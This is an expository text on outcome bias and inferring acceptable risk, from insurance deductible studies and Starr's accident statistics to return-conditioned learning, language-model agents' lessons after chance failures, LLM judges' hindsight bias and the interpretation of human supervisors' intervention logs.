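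It is therefore as important to hide good outcomes from raters as bad ones, especially when accidents are rare. Suppose a short gap gets Aiyer and colleagues' average ratings of 1.78 after a safe trip and 0.68 after a crash. A driver who crashes on 1 trip in 1,000 will have an average rating only about 0.001 points below 1.78. Nearly all the ratings will follow safe trips, so outcome bias will mostly make the short gap look better than it should. Raters could instead watch recordings that stop before the lead car brakes. Their ratings would still depend on how dangerous they thought the gap was and how cautious they were themselves.

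Comparing decisions side by side seems to help less. Students in the first Baron and Hershey experiment saw both versions of each case and gave them the same rating 46% of the time, partly because many remembered their earlier answer. For the doctor's decision about the heart operation, ratings after success and failure differed by 0.90 points, compared with 1.36 in the replication, where each person saw only one version. For the patient's decision, the differences were 0.25 and 0.86. The two studies used different kinds of participants, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from seeing both versions. Baron and Hershey spread the two versions apart, and putting them next to each other might reduce the bias further.

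Simply telling people to ignore the outcome is not enough. Baron and Hershey's instructions asked students to judge the decision itself, and four students who said they had ignored the outcome still rated successes higher by between 0.29 and 1.43 points. Directing attention to the decision maker's reasons is more promising. According to Aiyer and colleagues, Sezer and colleagues reduced outcome bias in 2016 by making people's intentions more prominent before asking for a rating, and another study found less bias among more senior people. (*Lessons from Luck*, from 2026, tests a similar instruction on language models that write lessons for later decisions.)

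An organisation could combine these remedies by reviewing its successes and failures together, without telling reviewers which is which. The Shuttle's first 24 flights all came home safely, so reviewers using this method would have had to judge each launch by its temperature and the state of its seals.

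## What accident statistics and insurance choices reveal about accepted risk

Luck affects a country's accident statistics far less than it affects one driver's record or the results of the Space Shuttle's first 24 flights. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at UCLA, proposed using national accident statistics to find out how much risk a society accepts. He assumed that society had arrived at acceptable balances between a technology's benefits and its costs "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". If that is right, analysts can infer the acceptable level of risk from the death rates of technologies already in use and apply it to new ones.

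### Starr's patterns

Starr compared death rates with benefits measured in money. Among miners, accident rates rose roughly with the cube of wages. Starr estimated the risks and benefits of several other activities, divided them into voluntary and involuntary ones, and reported the same cubic relation in both groups. For a given benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones. Participation in activities such as driving had grown as their risk fell towards the risk of dying from disease, so Starr suggested that people judge other risks against that level.

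Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, tried to reproduce Starr's results from the same data. They pointed out that even a miner in no danger would earn a basic wage, which they put at $2 an hour. After they subtracted it, risk rose roughly in proportion to the extra pay. For voluntary activities, the best fit made risk proportional to benefit to the power of 1.8. For involuntary activities, the power was about six, but that curve rested on only three points (motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power) because Starr had not estimated a benefit for the fourth, natural hazards. Doubling the benefit multiplies the acceptable risk by 8 under Starr's rule, by 3.5 under the refitted voluntary curve and by 64 under the involuntary one.

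The thousandfold gap is just as fragile. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen estimated about $100 from the utilities' output. Under a cubic rule, cutting the benefit to a tenth cuts the acceptable risk to a thousandth, so this change alone would move electricity from Starr's involuntary curve to the voluntary one. Otway and Cohen acknowledged that Starr had attached proper caveats to his results, but others often cited the results without them.

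### What the statistics assume

Even perfect estimates would reveal accepted risk only if people knew the risks, had alternatives and endorsed the level they ended up with.

People often didn't know the risks they were taking. Someone who took up smoking before doctors understood its dangers did not accept those dangers in any useful sense. Otway and Cohen note that accident records show the actual risk but not what people thought it was at the time, so the records can't separate people's caution from their beliefs about the risk, just as one driver's gap can't.

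Mining gives some reason to doubt that workers had good alternatives. Small coal mines had higher accident rates than large ones but generally paid less. If miners had known this and could easily have moved, small mines would probably have had to pay more, unless they had other attractions. At least some miners probably didn't know the difference or had nowhere better to go. Starr's involuntary category also includes motor vehicles, which many people cannot practically avoid.

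If a society sets its risks by trial and error, it may still be correcting its mistakes when the analyst measures it, which makes it hard to assume that people endorsed the result. US road deaths per mile fell by 37% between 1994 and 2013. The 1994 rate may have been higher than people wanted, or they may have wanted the same trade-off between money and safety throughout, and safer cars gave them fewer deaths for the same money. We can't tell which from the death rates alone.

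Deciding what counts as a benefit is also a problem. The archival *Note on Starr's analysis* points out that people value some activities partly for a thrill linked to the risk itself. It also raises the question of where one activity ends and another begins, since the risks and costs of driving or owning a gun vary widely from case to case.

### Asking people what they would accept

Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, directly asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risk and benefit of 30 activities and technologies. They also asked how much riskier each could be and still be acceptable, or how much safer it would have to be to become acceptable.

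The participants generally thought that current risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society had already reached an acceptable balance. They also saw little systematic relationship between the current risks and benefits of the 30 items. But after the researchers adjusted the risks to the levels that participants called acceptable, the more beneficial activities had higher risks. Starr may therefore have been right that people will accept more risk for more benefit, but wrong to infer how much from existing death rates.

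However, the participants' answers had no consequences for them. Someone can say that driving should be ten times safer without being willing to drive more slowly or pay for a better car. The participants were also a small and unusual group. *What makes risk acceptable?* later repeated the study, with minimal changes, among a more diverse group of US residents. That helps with the sample, but the answers still had no consequences for the people giving them.

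The answers are also hard to turn into an acceptable accident rate, because people give them relative to the risk they perceive. Suppose someone thinks a technology kills 100 times as many people as it does, and says it should be 10 times safer. They would accept a death rate 10 times the actual one, even though they consider the technology too dangerous. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, reviewed psychological and political research and doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold.

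### One choice of deductible

Insurance records combine the strengths of both methods because they show accidents among large numbers of people as well as choices that cost those people money. The most useful choice is that of the deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays the rest. A lower deductible means a higher premium but less to pay after an accident.

Cohen and Einav (2007), in *Estimating Risk Preferences from Deductible Choice*, studied all 105,800 new customers of an Israeli car insurer between 1994 and 1999. The average customer could pay $55 more a year for a low deductible that saved $182 on each claim. The low deductible therefore pays for itself, on average, for a driver who makes at least 0.302 claims a year ($55/$182). The average driver made 0.245 claims a year and so would pay $55 to save about $45, but 18% of customers bought the low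 deductible.

We can calculate how risk-averse such a buyer must be. Cohen and Einav use a coefficient, r, which is zero for a risk-neutral person and higher for someone who dislikes risk more. A driver is indifferent between the two deductibles when

r ≈ [Δp/(λΔd) − 1]/d

where Δp is the extra premium, λ is the number of claims the driver expects per year, Δd is the saving per claim, and d is the average of the two deductibles. This insurer set the low deductible at 60% of the regular one, so a saving of $182 implies deductibles of $273 and $455, with an average of $364. With a λ of 0.245, r comes to 0.00064 per dollar. Someone with that r would flip a coin to win $100 only if they stood to lose no more than about $94.

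This assumes that the driver expects 0.245 claims. The table shows what the same purchase would imply about drivers with other beliefs.

| Claims the driver expects per year | Average yearly saving the driver expects, for $55 | Most the driver would risk losing on a coin flip to win $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $18 | $62 or less |
| 0.245 | $45 | $94 or less |
| 0.302 | $55 | $100 or less |
| 0.35 | $64 | $104 or less |

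A driver who expects 0.35 claims could therefore buy the low deductible even if they slightly liked risk.

### What claims add

Insurance claims are useful because they show how often similar drivers have accidents. One driver's claims are weak evidence of that driver's accident rate, since someone who averages 0.245 claims a year has a 78% chance of making none in a given year. But the customers in the Israeli data made so many claims in total that chance would move their average rate by less than 1%.

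Claims also show how much drivers differ. If every driver averaged 0.245 claims a year, about 2.5% would make two or more in a year. A larger share would mean that some drivers have higher rates than others. Cohen and Einav used the pattern of claims to estimate this spread, and then estimated the risk aversion needed to explain the deductibles people chose. The insurer's price changes over time also helped, because similar customers faced different offers.

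People with higher claim rates tended to buy more cover. Those who chose the low deductible made 0.309 claims a year, compared with 0.232 for those who chose the regular one. Although 0.309 is just above the break-even point, the buyers were not all bad drivers who knew it. Many had low claim rates, and Cohen and Einav's model can explain their choice only with considerable risk aversion.

In Cohen and Einav's main model, a person with the average r would risk losing only $56 to win $100, but the median person was almost risk-neutral about bets of this size. The average is high because the model includes a minority with very strong risk aversion, and how high it is depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. When Cohen and Einav instead gave each customer about the lowest r that could explain that customer's choice, a person with the average r would risk losing $88.50 to win $100.

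The difference between the average and the median makes it hard to choose a single acceptable risk level for a society. A rule based on the average r would make most of these customers pay for more protection than they want, while one based on the median would leave the cautious minority underinsured. With more data, researchers could measure this disagreement among customers more precisely, but they could not remove it.

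### Caution with money and caution on the road

People's choice of deductible shows how they feel about losing $182, which may differ from how they feel about being hurt. The policies in this study did not cover death or injury, and the deductible leaves out other costs of an accident, such as time spent on repairs. If those costs were as large as the average deductible, Cohen and Einav's estimates of risk aversion would be twice as high as they should be. Salespeople also pushed the regular deductible in later years, which would have made customers look less risk-averse than they were.

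Cohen and Einav found that people who are careful with money tend to have more accidents, contrary to what we might expect. After they accounted for characteristics such as age and type of car, the correlation between risk aversion and claim rates was 0.84. Part of the reason may be that some risk-averse people drive more, since the correlation fell to 0.68 when they included customers' own estimates of their mileage.

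The estimated correlation between risk aversion and claim risk is much less secure than the estimates of risk aversion. When Cohen and Einav replaced their standard model of claims with one in which the same driver rarely makes several claims, the correlation changed to nearly −1. We therefore can't tell from the data whether financially cautious people are safer or more dangerous drivers, and we shouldn't use a clean driving record as evidence of financial caution, or the reverse.

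### Whether drivers know their own claim rates

Cohen and Einav's main model assumes that each customer correctly estimates their own claim rate. To test this assumption, they restricted the sample to drivers with at least ten years' experience, who should know their own rates better, and got almost the same results as with the full sample. They also tried a model in which drivers learn their rates only from their own claims, which gave somewhat lower estimates of risk aversion but the same general pattern.

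These tests are reassuring about some errors but not all. Ten years of driving at 0.245 claims a year produces only two or three claims, so drivers who learn from their claims still rely heavily on their starting beliefs. The learning model assumes those beliefs are reasonable. But if most drivers think they are safer than average, as in the experiment Evans describes, the ones who buy low deductibles must be even more risk-averse than Cohen and Einav estimate.

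### Distorted or mistaken probabilities

In *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (2013), Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues allowed for the possibility that people act as if their claim probability were different from the true one. They studied 4,170 US households that had each chosen three deductibles, one for collisions, one for other damage to a car (such as theft or fire), and one for their home. They predicted each household's claim probabilities from more than a million yearly records for car insurance and more than a million for home insurance. The predicted probabilities averaged 6.9% for collisions, 2.1% for other car damage and 8.4% for homes.

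Their method works because these households had more than two deductibles to choose from. Suppose a household has a 5% chance of a claim and would pay at most $50 to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500, which saves only $25 on average. The household may be risk-neutral but act as if the probability were 10%, or it may use the correct 5% and be risk-averse, with an r of 0.00222. We can distinguish the two by what it would pay to lower the deductible again, from $500 to $250. The risk-neutral household would pay $25, half as much for half the reduction. The risk-averse one would pay only $18.61, because it minds large losses disproportionately and has already removed the largest part of its possible loss.

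Barseghyan and colleagues estimated a coefficient of risk aversion, r, of 0.0129 when they assumed that households used the true probabilities. When they dropped this assumption, r fell to 0.00064, about a twentieth of the first estimate. Households acted as if a 2% chance of a claim were 8%, a 5% chance were 11% and a 10% chance were 16%.

The table shows the most that a household would pay, under each explanation, to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500.

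| True chance of a claim | Average saving | Risk aversion alone (r = 0.0129) | Distorted probabilities and mild risk aversion (r = 0.00064) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 | $34 | $57 |
| 5% | $25 | $75 | $75 |
| 10% | $50 | $131 | $104 |

Both explanations predict the same choice when the chance of a claim is 5%, so an analyst who saw only households with that probability could not tell which was right. The predictions differ at other probabilities. Strong risk aversion alone predicts that households respond more to the chance of a claim than they did, and mild risk aversion with distorted probabilities fitted their choices better. In the 5% row, mild risk aversion with the true probability would justify paying only $35, so most of the $75 comes from the distortion.

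The average distortion stayed about the same when Barseghyan and colleagues let households differ from one another or changed other assumptions. The estimate of r was less stable, more than doubling in some versions and almost disappearing in others. The researchers also simulated the households' choices with and without random error. The two versions matched only about half the time, so a single household's deductible is weak evidence about its attitude to risk.

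Part of the distortion may be an attitude rather than a mistake. People may know that the chance of a claim is 5% but weight it as if it were 11% when they decide, which psychologists call probability weighting. Buchak's risk function, which explained Bob's reluctance to bet on a fair coin, works in a similar way. Or people may simply think that the chance is 11%. Barseghyan and colleagues say they cannot distinguish these possibilities with their data. They could rule out a dislike of doing worse than expected and a particular form of aversion to disappointment, at least as the sole cause, because both predict that the distortion should almost vanish when a claim is very unlikely.

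The distinction matters for advising a household, though not for predicting which deductible it will buy next year. Accurate information should lower the amount the household is willing to pay from $75 to $35 if it has overestimated the risk, but should change nothing if it already knows the risk and gives it extra weight.

### Separating beliefs from weights

*Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, a survey by the same economists, explains that under standard expected utility, people's attitudes to risk can vary for only two reasons, the shape of their utility functions and their beliefs. In *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus*, Starc, Ericson and colleagues (2016) use this to infer both from choices between insurance plans, without needing claims data or assuming that beliefs are correct. In the example with two steps, an analyst who sees that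 a household will pay up to $50 for the first step and up to $25 for the second can conclude that it is risk-neutral and believes the chance of a claim is 10%. Comparing that figure with actual claims would show whether the belief is wrong.

This improves on assuming that people know their own accident rates, but it is still an inference from choices. If the household uses probability weighting, 10% is the weight it gives to a claim, which may differ from the probability it believes a claim has.

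To separate the effect of beliefs from that of probability weighting, researchers would also need to measure beliefs, for example by asking each household how likely it is to make a claim in the next year. If a household acts as if the chance were 11% and also says 11%, its belief explains the distortion. If it says 5%, weighting is the better explanation. Answers about rare harms can be unreliable, as in the Fortaleza survey, so researchers could check them with the lottery-ticket comparison, which works even for people who weight probabilities.

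When new customers of the Israeli company reported their own past claims, they averaged 0.06 a year, about a quarter of the rate at which they later claimed. Someone other than the insurer should probably ask people about their past claims.

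## How learning systems mistake lucky outcomes for good decisions

A machine that learns by copying whatever came before a good result can mistake luck for good judgment. If a tailgater and a careful driver both arrive safely, it will copy both. Language models that write themselves notes after each task can also turn a chance result into a rule.

### Asking for a good result

Most reinforcement learning estimates how good each action is. Return-conditioned learning treats the problem as one of prediction instead. A run's return is its total reward, and a model learns from recorded runs to predict

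p(a | s, R)

which is the probability of action a in state s, given that the run ended with return R. An engineer then enters a high return as the target, and the machine does whatever usually came before a result that good. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea in 2019, and a popular version, Decision Transformer, followed in 2021. It did well on standard tests, but most of those involved little or no chance.

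*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed that the method can fail when chance affects the result, even with unlimited data. The simplest example has three actions, which appear equally often in the training data. One always gives a reward of 1. The other two are gambles that lose 2.5 and 5 on average, but the one with the smaller average loss also gives a reward of 1 half the time.

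Suppose we ask for a return of 1. Every run with the safe action qualifies, and so does half of the runs with the smaller gamble, so a third of the qualifying runs are gambles. A machine that copies these runs will earn an average of

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

when it could have earned 1 every time. More data won't help, because the model learns only from the gambles that paid off, and these will still be a third of the qualifying runs.

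The same thing happened in two games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except that it sometimes failed to block the rightmost column. The machine moved first and could always win by playing well, but half of its training games came from a player who stacked pieces on the right, relying on the opponent not to block them. The other was a simplified version of 2048, a sliding puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. The table shows the best average score for each method, where 1 is the highest possible.

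| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning (a conventional method) | ESPER (the proposed remedy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues proved that a machine trained this way can reliably reach a target only if

p(next state | history) = p(next state | history, target reached)

When we learn that a run reached the target, we must learn nothing new about the chance events in that run. The average payout of the chosen action meets this requirement because it is the same whether the gamble won or lost, but a payout of 1 does not, because it occurs only when the gamble wins.

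ESPER therefore replaces each run's return with an average:

1. A neural network sorts the runs into groups. Training rewards it for groups that reveal how the player behaved, and penalises it for groups that help a second network predict what the environment will do next. This keeps lucky and unlucky runs of the same behaviour together.
2. Another network estimates the average return of each group.
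3. The final model learns to predict actions from this average instead of from the run's own return.

The method depends on the second network predicting the environment reasonably well. Paster and colleagues corrected their theory after other researchers found a counterexample. The guarantee now requires a machine that remembers the whole run, although versions without memory worked well in practice.

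### When copying success works

*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in several important cases, these methods come close to the best possible behaviour if the environment is close enough to deterministic. In more random environments, a tiny shift in the probabilities can abruptly change performance.

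A machine can come close to the best possible driving performance and still crash ten times as often, just as it can when matching an expert's distribution of rewards. Driving may look nearly deterministic because even the riskier driver in the earlier examples completes 999 of 1,000 trips safely.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studied the simpler practice of copying only successful runs. AI developers often train language models this way, generating many answers and training on the good ones. Russo proved that if each run either succeeds or fails and the copying is exact, the new policy is never worse than the old one. This fits the gambling example, where choosing at random loses 2.17 on average and copying the runs that paid 1 loses only 0.17.

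The improvement can be very small, however. For a single decision, the success rate rises by a proportion equal to

(standard deviation of the actions' success rates / average success rate)²

Suppose two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Copying only the successful attempts raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the gain from always choosing the better action.

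The guarantee can also fail when engineers copy every run whose return exceeds some threshold. In one of Russo's examples, 99 options pay 0.5 on average but usually pay close to 0 or 1, and one option reliably pays about 0.9. A fairly high threshold favours the reliable option, but a very high one favours the volatile options because only they often pay almost 1. The machine then does slightly worse than if it had chosen at random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise warns that asking for a high return selects actions that sometimes return a lot instead of actions with a high average return.

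### Filtering out accidents

Deleting the accidents from a set of demonstrations does almost nothing to make it safer. Suppose half of the recorded runs are risky, with an accident rate of 1 in 1,000, and half are careful, with a rate of 1 in 10,000. If engineers keep only the accident-free runs, the risky share becomes

0.999 / (0.999 + 0.9999) = 49.98%

A machine that copies only the accident-free runs will have about one fewer accident per 5 million trips than one that copies every run. The engineers could record the new machine's driving, keep the accident-free trips and train again. But each round changes the ratio of careful to risky runs only as much as one accident-free trip changes an observer's odds that a driver is careful, so they would need about 3,330 rounds to get 20 careful runs for every risky one.

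If the engineers also select for speed, the share of risky runs in the data can grow. Suppose 60% of the accident-free risky runs beat a target time, but only 40% of the accident-free careful ones do. Keeping only the runs that beat it raises the risky share from 50% to 60% and the machine's accident rate by 16%. After five rounds with the same target, 88% of the runs are risky, even though the engineers have never trained the machine on a run that ended in an accident.

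Return-conditioned learning can even favor the choice that is worse on average. In the earlier example, the short gap costs an average of $10 per trip, all from crashes, and the long gap costs $6, mostly from delay. A machine asked for a trip with no delay and no crash will always keep the short gap, because no trip with the long gap meets both conditions.

ESPER's averages would correct this if they were accurate, but 500 trips with the short gap have a 61% chance of containing no crash, which would make the short gap seem to cost nothing. The engineers would need about 27,500 trips with each gap for the $4 difference to be twice its standard error. If they can measure the gap, they should instead select runs by gap, using a separate estimate of how dangerous each distance is.

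### Lessons from a chance failure

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, often write lessons after one task and read them before the next. *Lessons from Luck*, an October 2026 study by Kazuki Nakayashiki, tested whether chance in one task affects later tasks through these lessons. Nakayashiki registered the design and analysis before collecting the main data.

The study used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records. Each had two tools that cost the same, and a log showed that one had succeeded in 80% to 93% of recent runs and the other in 50% to 70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent had used one of the tools and either succeeded or failed. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then saw the log, the previous result and one note, and chose which tool to call first. Eleven models gave 90,084 answers, including those for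 several variations.

| Previous run | Chose the worse tool after reading the lesson | Chose the worse tool after reading an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool succeeded | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.1% |

In a sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145. One more failure should hardly have mattered, because it would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the worse tool's 60.4%.

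Some of the switching may have been reasonable. In half of the tasks, the log contained no statement that failures were independent, so a recent failure might have meant that the tool was broken. The lessons had an effect of about 18 percentage points in these tasks. The effect was about 4 points in the tasks where the log did contain that statement, and only this smaller effect is clearly a mistake.

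The lessons were harmful only when combined with news of the failure. When the same lessons followed a report that the better tool had succeeded, models chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. In three examples that Nakayashiki prints, the lesson advised switching tools if one failed during a run, and the model applied this advice at the start of the next run. No test included a note that only repeated the news of the failure, so the advice may not have been the whole cause.

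After a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one of its lessons, Opus 5.5 described the failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Chance failures clearly affected the choices of six of the eleven models. Two of these, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7, almost always ignored a planted note that gave no reason for its instruction to use the worse tool, so a test that used only planted notes would have missed their weakness.

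Nakayashiki tried two remedies. The original method has separate instructions for successes and failures, and the one for failures is to explain why the run failed, which implies that something needs fixing. Adding three sentences with instructions to judge the decision by what was known beforehand reduced the 11.6% to 7.5%. Using a single instruction for both results, which allowed the model to answer that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%. Neither remedy worked for every model. Mistral Large 4 chose the worse tool 16.9% of the time with the original instructions, 18.4% with the extra sentences and 15.2% with the single instruction. Nakayashiki did not test whether these remedies would stop an agent from learning that a tool really had broken.

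The results after lucky successes are more encouraging, but they probably don't extend to rare accidents. The estimated effect of the lessons was only 0.2 percentage points, and the results ruled out an effect of 10 points or more. But the models could easily see in the log that the worse tool failed in 30% to 50% of runs. A log of 500 trips with a short gap would probably contain no accidents, so a model would have no reason to doubt a lesson that recommended tailgating. Each model also read only one lesson, once, and real agents may accumulate many.

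### Hindsight and credit in language models

Developers also use language models to grade other models' work. Some act as judges and write assessments, while reward models produce scores for training. If these grades depend on luck, training will reward lucky decisions.

Some evidence suggests that language models judge with hindsight. *Lessons from Luck* describes a 2024 study by Almeida and colleagues, which repeated an experiment about legal responsibility and found much larger hindsight effects in language models than in people. A 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues found that showing models a patient's complete timeline shifted their clinical judgements.

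Models also differ in how they explain results. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, gave three open models short descriptions of people succeeding or failing, such as winning a mathematics competition. The models could attribute each result to effort, ability, the difficulty of the task or luck. The researchers subtracted the probabilities of the two external explanations from those of the two internal ones:

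d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck)

The smallest model, Aya-Expanse-8B, tended to attribute both successes and failures to difficulty and luck. The two larger ones, Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, most often cited effort. Explanations also changed with the person's apparent gender, race, religion or nationality. The descriptions contained too little information for any explanation to be correct, so the answers show the models' tendencies more than their accuracy. An accident-free record often contains too little information as well, so one model might attribute it to the driver and another to luck.

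The evidence about judges and reward models is less direct. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a known bias in which judges overlook errors in reasoning and look only at whether the final answer is correct. A judge with this bias would score a lucky guess as highly as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

Other studies have changed what a judge was told about a piece of work without changing its outcome. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge inspected a database and confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows correctly, but still failed the run after seeing a false "expert" warning, scoring it 0.70 instead of 0.99. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested whether earlier scores influence a judge, and found that neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect in the one case where it tried them.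 Warnings did not eliminate outcome bias in people either.

A better test of outcome bias would give a judge the same run with different endings. This should be easier with models than with people, because a new session doesn't include the model's previous answer. Developers can also remove the ending before the judge sees the run, which is the most reliable remedy for outcome bias in people.

### Scoring decisions without their results

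Another option is to ask whether a decision makes sense given the decision maker's own beliefs and goals. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, argues for this because results depend partly on luck, and because experts may disagree about which choice was correct. The proposed standard is expected utility, calculated with the decision maker's own probabilities. If option r has expected utility η(r), Helzner assumes that

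P(choose r) = exp(αη(r)) / Σ exp(αη(j))

where the sum covers all the available options j. The score is α. At zero, choices are random, and as α grows, the decision maker more reliably picks the option that is best by their own standards.

Helzner tried this on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with insurance claims and gambles. Raising GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 1.5, which makes its output more random, reduced its α on the gambles from about 110 to 52. For two options whose expected utilities differ by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the odds of choosing the better one fell from about 250 to 1 to about 14 to 1. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were inconclusive.

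Because the method infers beliefs from choices, it has the same problem as the gap model. Helzner found that a realistic amount of data was enough to determine α fairly well but not to separate beliefs from utilities. A high α therefore indicates that a model is consistent, but not whether it is cautious or pessimistic.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, instead ask models for their probabilities. They ask for decisions in a separate session, so that stating a probability can't influence the choice, and then apply two tests. The first compares patients to whom a model gives the same chance of having a disease, such as 20%. If the patients it chooses to treat have the disease more often than the others, its decisions contain information that its stated probability left out. The second checks that, as the stated probability rises, the model moves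 towards actions that make more sense if the disease is present. Neither test requires knowing how the model values different results.

In four medical settings, the models' stated probabilities left out some of the information in their decisions, but only a little for the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) also found stated probabilities to be a useful but inexact guide to what models do. Weaker models acted at different probabilities when the researchers reworded the same problem.

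In the gap model, a score like this could reveal a problem before a crash. Suppose engineers want a caution of 10, and a driving system reports that b, the probability of an accident with no gap, is 0.05. The system should then keep a gap of 62.1 metres. If it keeps only 39.1 metres, the engineers can see the inconsistency on the first trip. But a system that reports a b of 0.005 and keeps 39.1 metres is consistent, even if it underestimates the danger as the cautious optimist did. The engineers must therefore also check the reported b against evidence about the road, such as how often lead cars brake hard.

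## What records of supervised AI systems say about acceptable risk

When a person watches an AI system and can stop it, an accident-free record depends on both the system and the supervisor. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 100 tasks, and its supervisor catches 95% of these errors in time. Accidents then occur in 1 of every 2,000 tasks, and the chance of completing 1,000 tasks without one is 61%. If the owner takes such a record as proof that the system is safe and removes the supervisor, the accident rate rises twentyfold, to 1 in 100.

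More clean tasks would not have warned the owner, because the accident rate of the pair is a product:

accident rate = rate of dangerous errors × share the supervisor misses

A much better system with a much worse supervisor can have the same rate.

| Dangerous errors | Share caught | Accident rate with the supervisor | Errors caught per 1,000 tasks | Accident rate without the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
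| 1 in 100 tasks | 95% | 1 in 2,000 | 9.5 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 tasks | 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 |

Reviewers can use the log of interventions to distinguish these two systems. After 1,000 tasks without an accident, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the accident rate of the system and its supervisor together. Ten justified interventions in those tasks suggest a rate of about 1% for the system alone.

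Supervisors can also cause accidents. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a crash report that Tesla sent to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, about a collision involving a remote operator. Removing a supervisor therefore increases the number of accidents only if the supervisor would have prevented more than they caused.

### What an intervention reveals

A supervisor steps in when the danger seems too great, so the timing is evidence of how much risk they accept. But it also depends on how quickly they react and whether they are paying attention. Suppose a car is closing on the one ahead at 10 metres per second, and the supervisor brakes at a distance of 20 metres, 2 seconds before a collision. If they took a second to react, they decided to brake at 30 metres. If they had also been looking away for a second, they would have decided at 40 metres had they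 been watching. The same log entry could therefore come from a supervisor whose limit is a time to collision of 2, 3 or 4 seconds.

Even a very cautious supervisor will wait longer to intervene if they trust the car to brake by itself. In the picture-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues, people who had been right on their own lost an average of 3.7 points of trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, when they resisted the automated aid's bad advice, and gained 1.2 points when its advice was good. If these averages held, their trust would grow as long as the aid was right more than about three-quarters of the time. A supervisor whose system errs in only 1 of 100 tasks may therefore trust it increasingly and watch it less.

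Interventions are hard to compare across organisations for the same reasons. In the 2010s, California began requiring companies that tested self-driving cars to report disengagements, in which the software hands over control or the safety driver takes it. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even if both use the same software.

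A second measurement can help explain why people intervene less often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic staff using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. The drop could mean that the agent improved or that people stopped checking. The agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so improvement probably explains at least part of the drop.

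### Simulating what would have happened

An intervention also hides the outcome that would have shown whether it was necessary. Engineers can estimate that outcome with counterfactual simulation:

1. Rebuild the scene from the recording, up to the moment before the supervisor took over.
2. Leave the software in control.
3. Simulate how other people on the road would have responded.
4. Repeat this many times with different responses, and count how often a crash follows.

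Suppose a supervisor intervened ten times in 1,000 tasks. In four of those cases, the simulated chance of a crash without the intervention is 70%, and in the other six it is 5%. On its own, the system would have had an accident in about three of those ten cases (4 × 0.7 + 6 × 0.05 = 3.1).

The accuracy of this estimate depends on how realistically the simulated people behave. If they brake faster than real drivers, they will prevent crashes that the software would have caused. In the simulations of traffic in Leeds, the choice of human driving model determined whether the predictions were useful. Replaying only the interventions also leaves out dangerous moments that the supervisor didn't notice and that ended harmlessly by luck, so engineers have to search the whole recording for them.

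Simulation can also help to estimate the supervisor's threshold. If they didn't intervene when the simulated chance of a crash was 2% but took over when it was 5%, we might put their limit somewhere between the two. But the supervisor acted on their own estimate of the risk, which may differ from the simulator's. To learn what they believed, we could pause the recording just before the takeover and ask them how likely they thought a crash was.

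### Learning from interventions

Developers can also train a system on its supervisor's interventions. The simplest method treats each correction as a demonstration of what the system should have done. Other methods also treat the actions just before a takeover as bad and those the supervisor left alone as acceptable, or penalize the system for every takeover.

Learning from the absence of an intervention requires an assumption about attention. A simple model is

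P(steps in) = a × P(would object if watching)

where a is the probability that the supervisor is watching. Suppose a supervisor steps in on 20% of the occasions when a car follows too closely. If they are always watching, they accept the short gap 80% of the time. If they watch only 20% of the time, they never accept it. A method that assumes constant attention will mistake the second supervisor for the first and learn to tailgate.

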